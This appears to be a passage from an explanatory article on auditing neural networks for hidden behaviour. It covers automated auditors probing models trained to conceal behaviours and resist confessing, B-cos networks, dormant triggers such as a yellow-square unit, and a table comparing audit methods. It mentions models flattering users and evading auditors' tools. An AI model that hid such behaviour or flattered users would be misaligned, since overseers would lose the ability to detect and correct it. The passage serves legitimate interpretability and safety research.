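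Despite this result, the latents may still have contained the relevant information. The autoencoder tool showed the auditor latents from one layer on 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered a behaviour that depends on a particular topic. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an auditor could fail to use a tool that produced good evidence. In some cases the auditor rarely called the tool, and in others it couldn't tell signal from noise or turn what it saw into a guess. The auditor here, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so a stronger one might benefit more.

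The best tool depended strongly on how the model had learned its behaviour. Audits using prompts for raw text succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. The prompts helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and the gain largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

No published audit of this kind seems to have used a template-matching language model. The models in *B-cos LM* are small text classifiers, and their explanations show which words contributed to a label. For a model that writes answers, the same calculation could show which words in a prompt contributed to the next word. That might help an auditor who had already caught the model flattering a user, but the auditor would first have to find a prompt that causes the flattery.

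### Matching the question to the network

Suppose a B-cos image classifier has a unit whose template is a small yellow square, and the unit changes the classification whenever the square is present. The unit outputs 0 on an ordinary photograph orthogonal to the template, so it doesn't appear in any map for that photograph. If the unit is in the first layer, an auditor might still find it by viewing its weights as an image, which would show the square. In a later layer, the weights apply to the outputs of other units, so the auditor would first have to know what those units represent.

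Weights that resemble inputs could therefore let an auditor find dormant behaviour without guessing the trigger, but only where the inputs to a unit are themselves readable. None of the B-cos experiments tested this. The table shows which audit questions an auditor can answer for each network.

| Question | B-cos network | Prototype network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did each part of this input contribute? | Exact, if nothing acts as an uncounted bias | Exact for prototype scores; usually approximate for pixels | Exact for ReLU networks without biases, but hard to read; otherwise usually approximate |
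| What would happen without that part? | Run the network again | Run the network again | Run the network again, except for small changes to a ReLU network |
| What does this internal unit respond to? | Unclear for most channels tested; clearer for latents | A stored example gives a clue, but the match may rest on something invisible | Unclear for many units; often clearer for latents |
| Does the network rely on a shortcut? | Maps can reveal one, and an edited input can confirm it | Pictures of prototypes can hide one | Attribution can suggest one, and an edited input can confirm it |
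| Does it behave differently on inputs nobody has tried? | Not from maps; readable templates might help in the first layer | Not from explanations of tested inputs | Searches with many prompts find some cases in language models |
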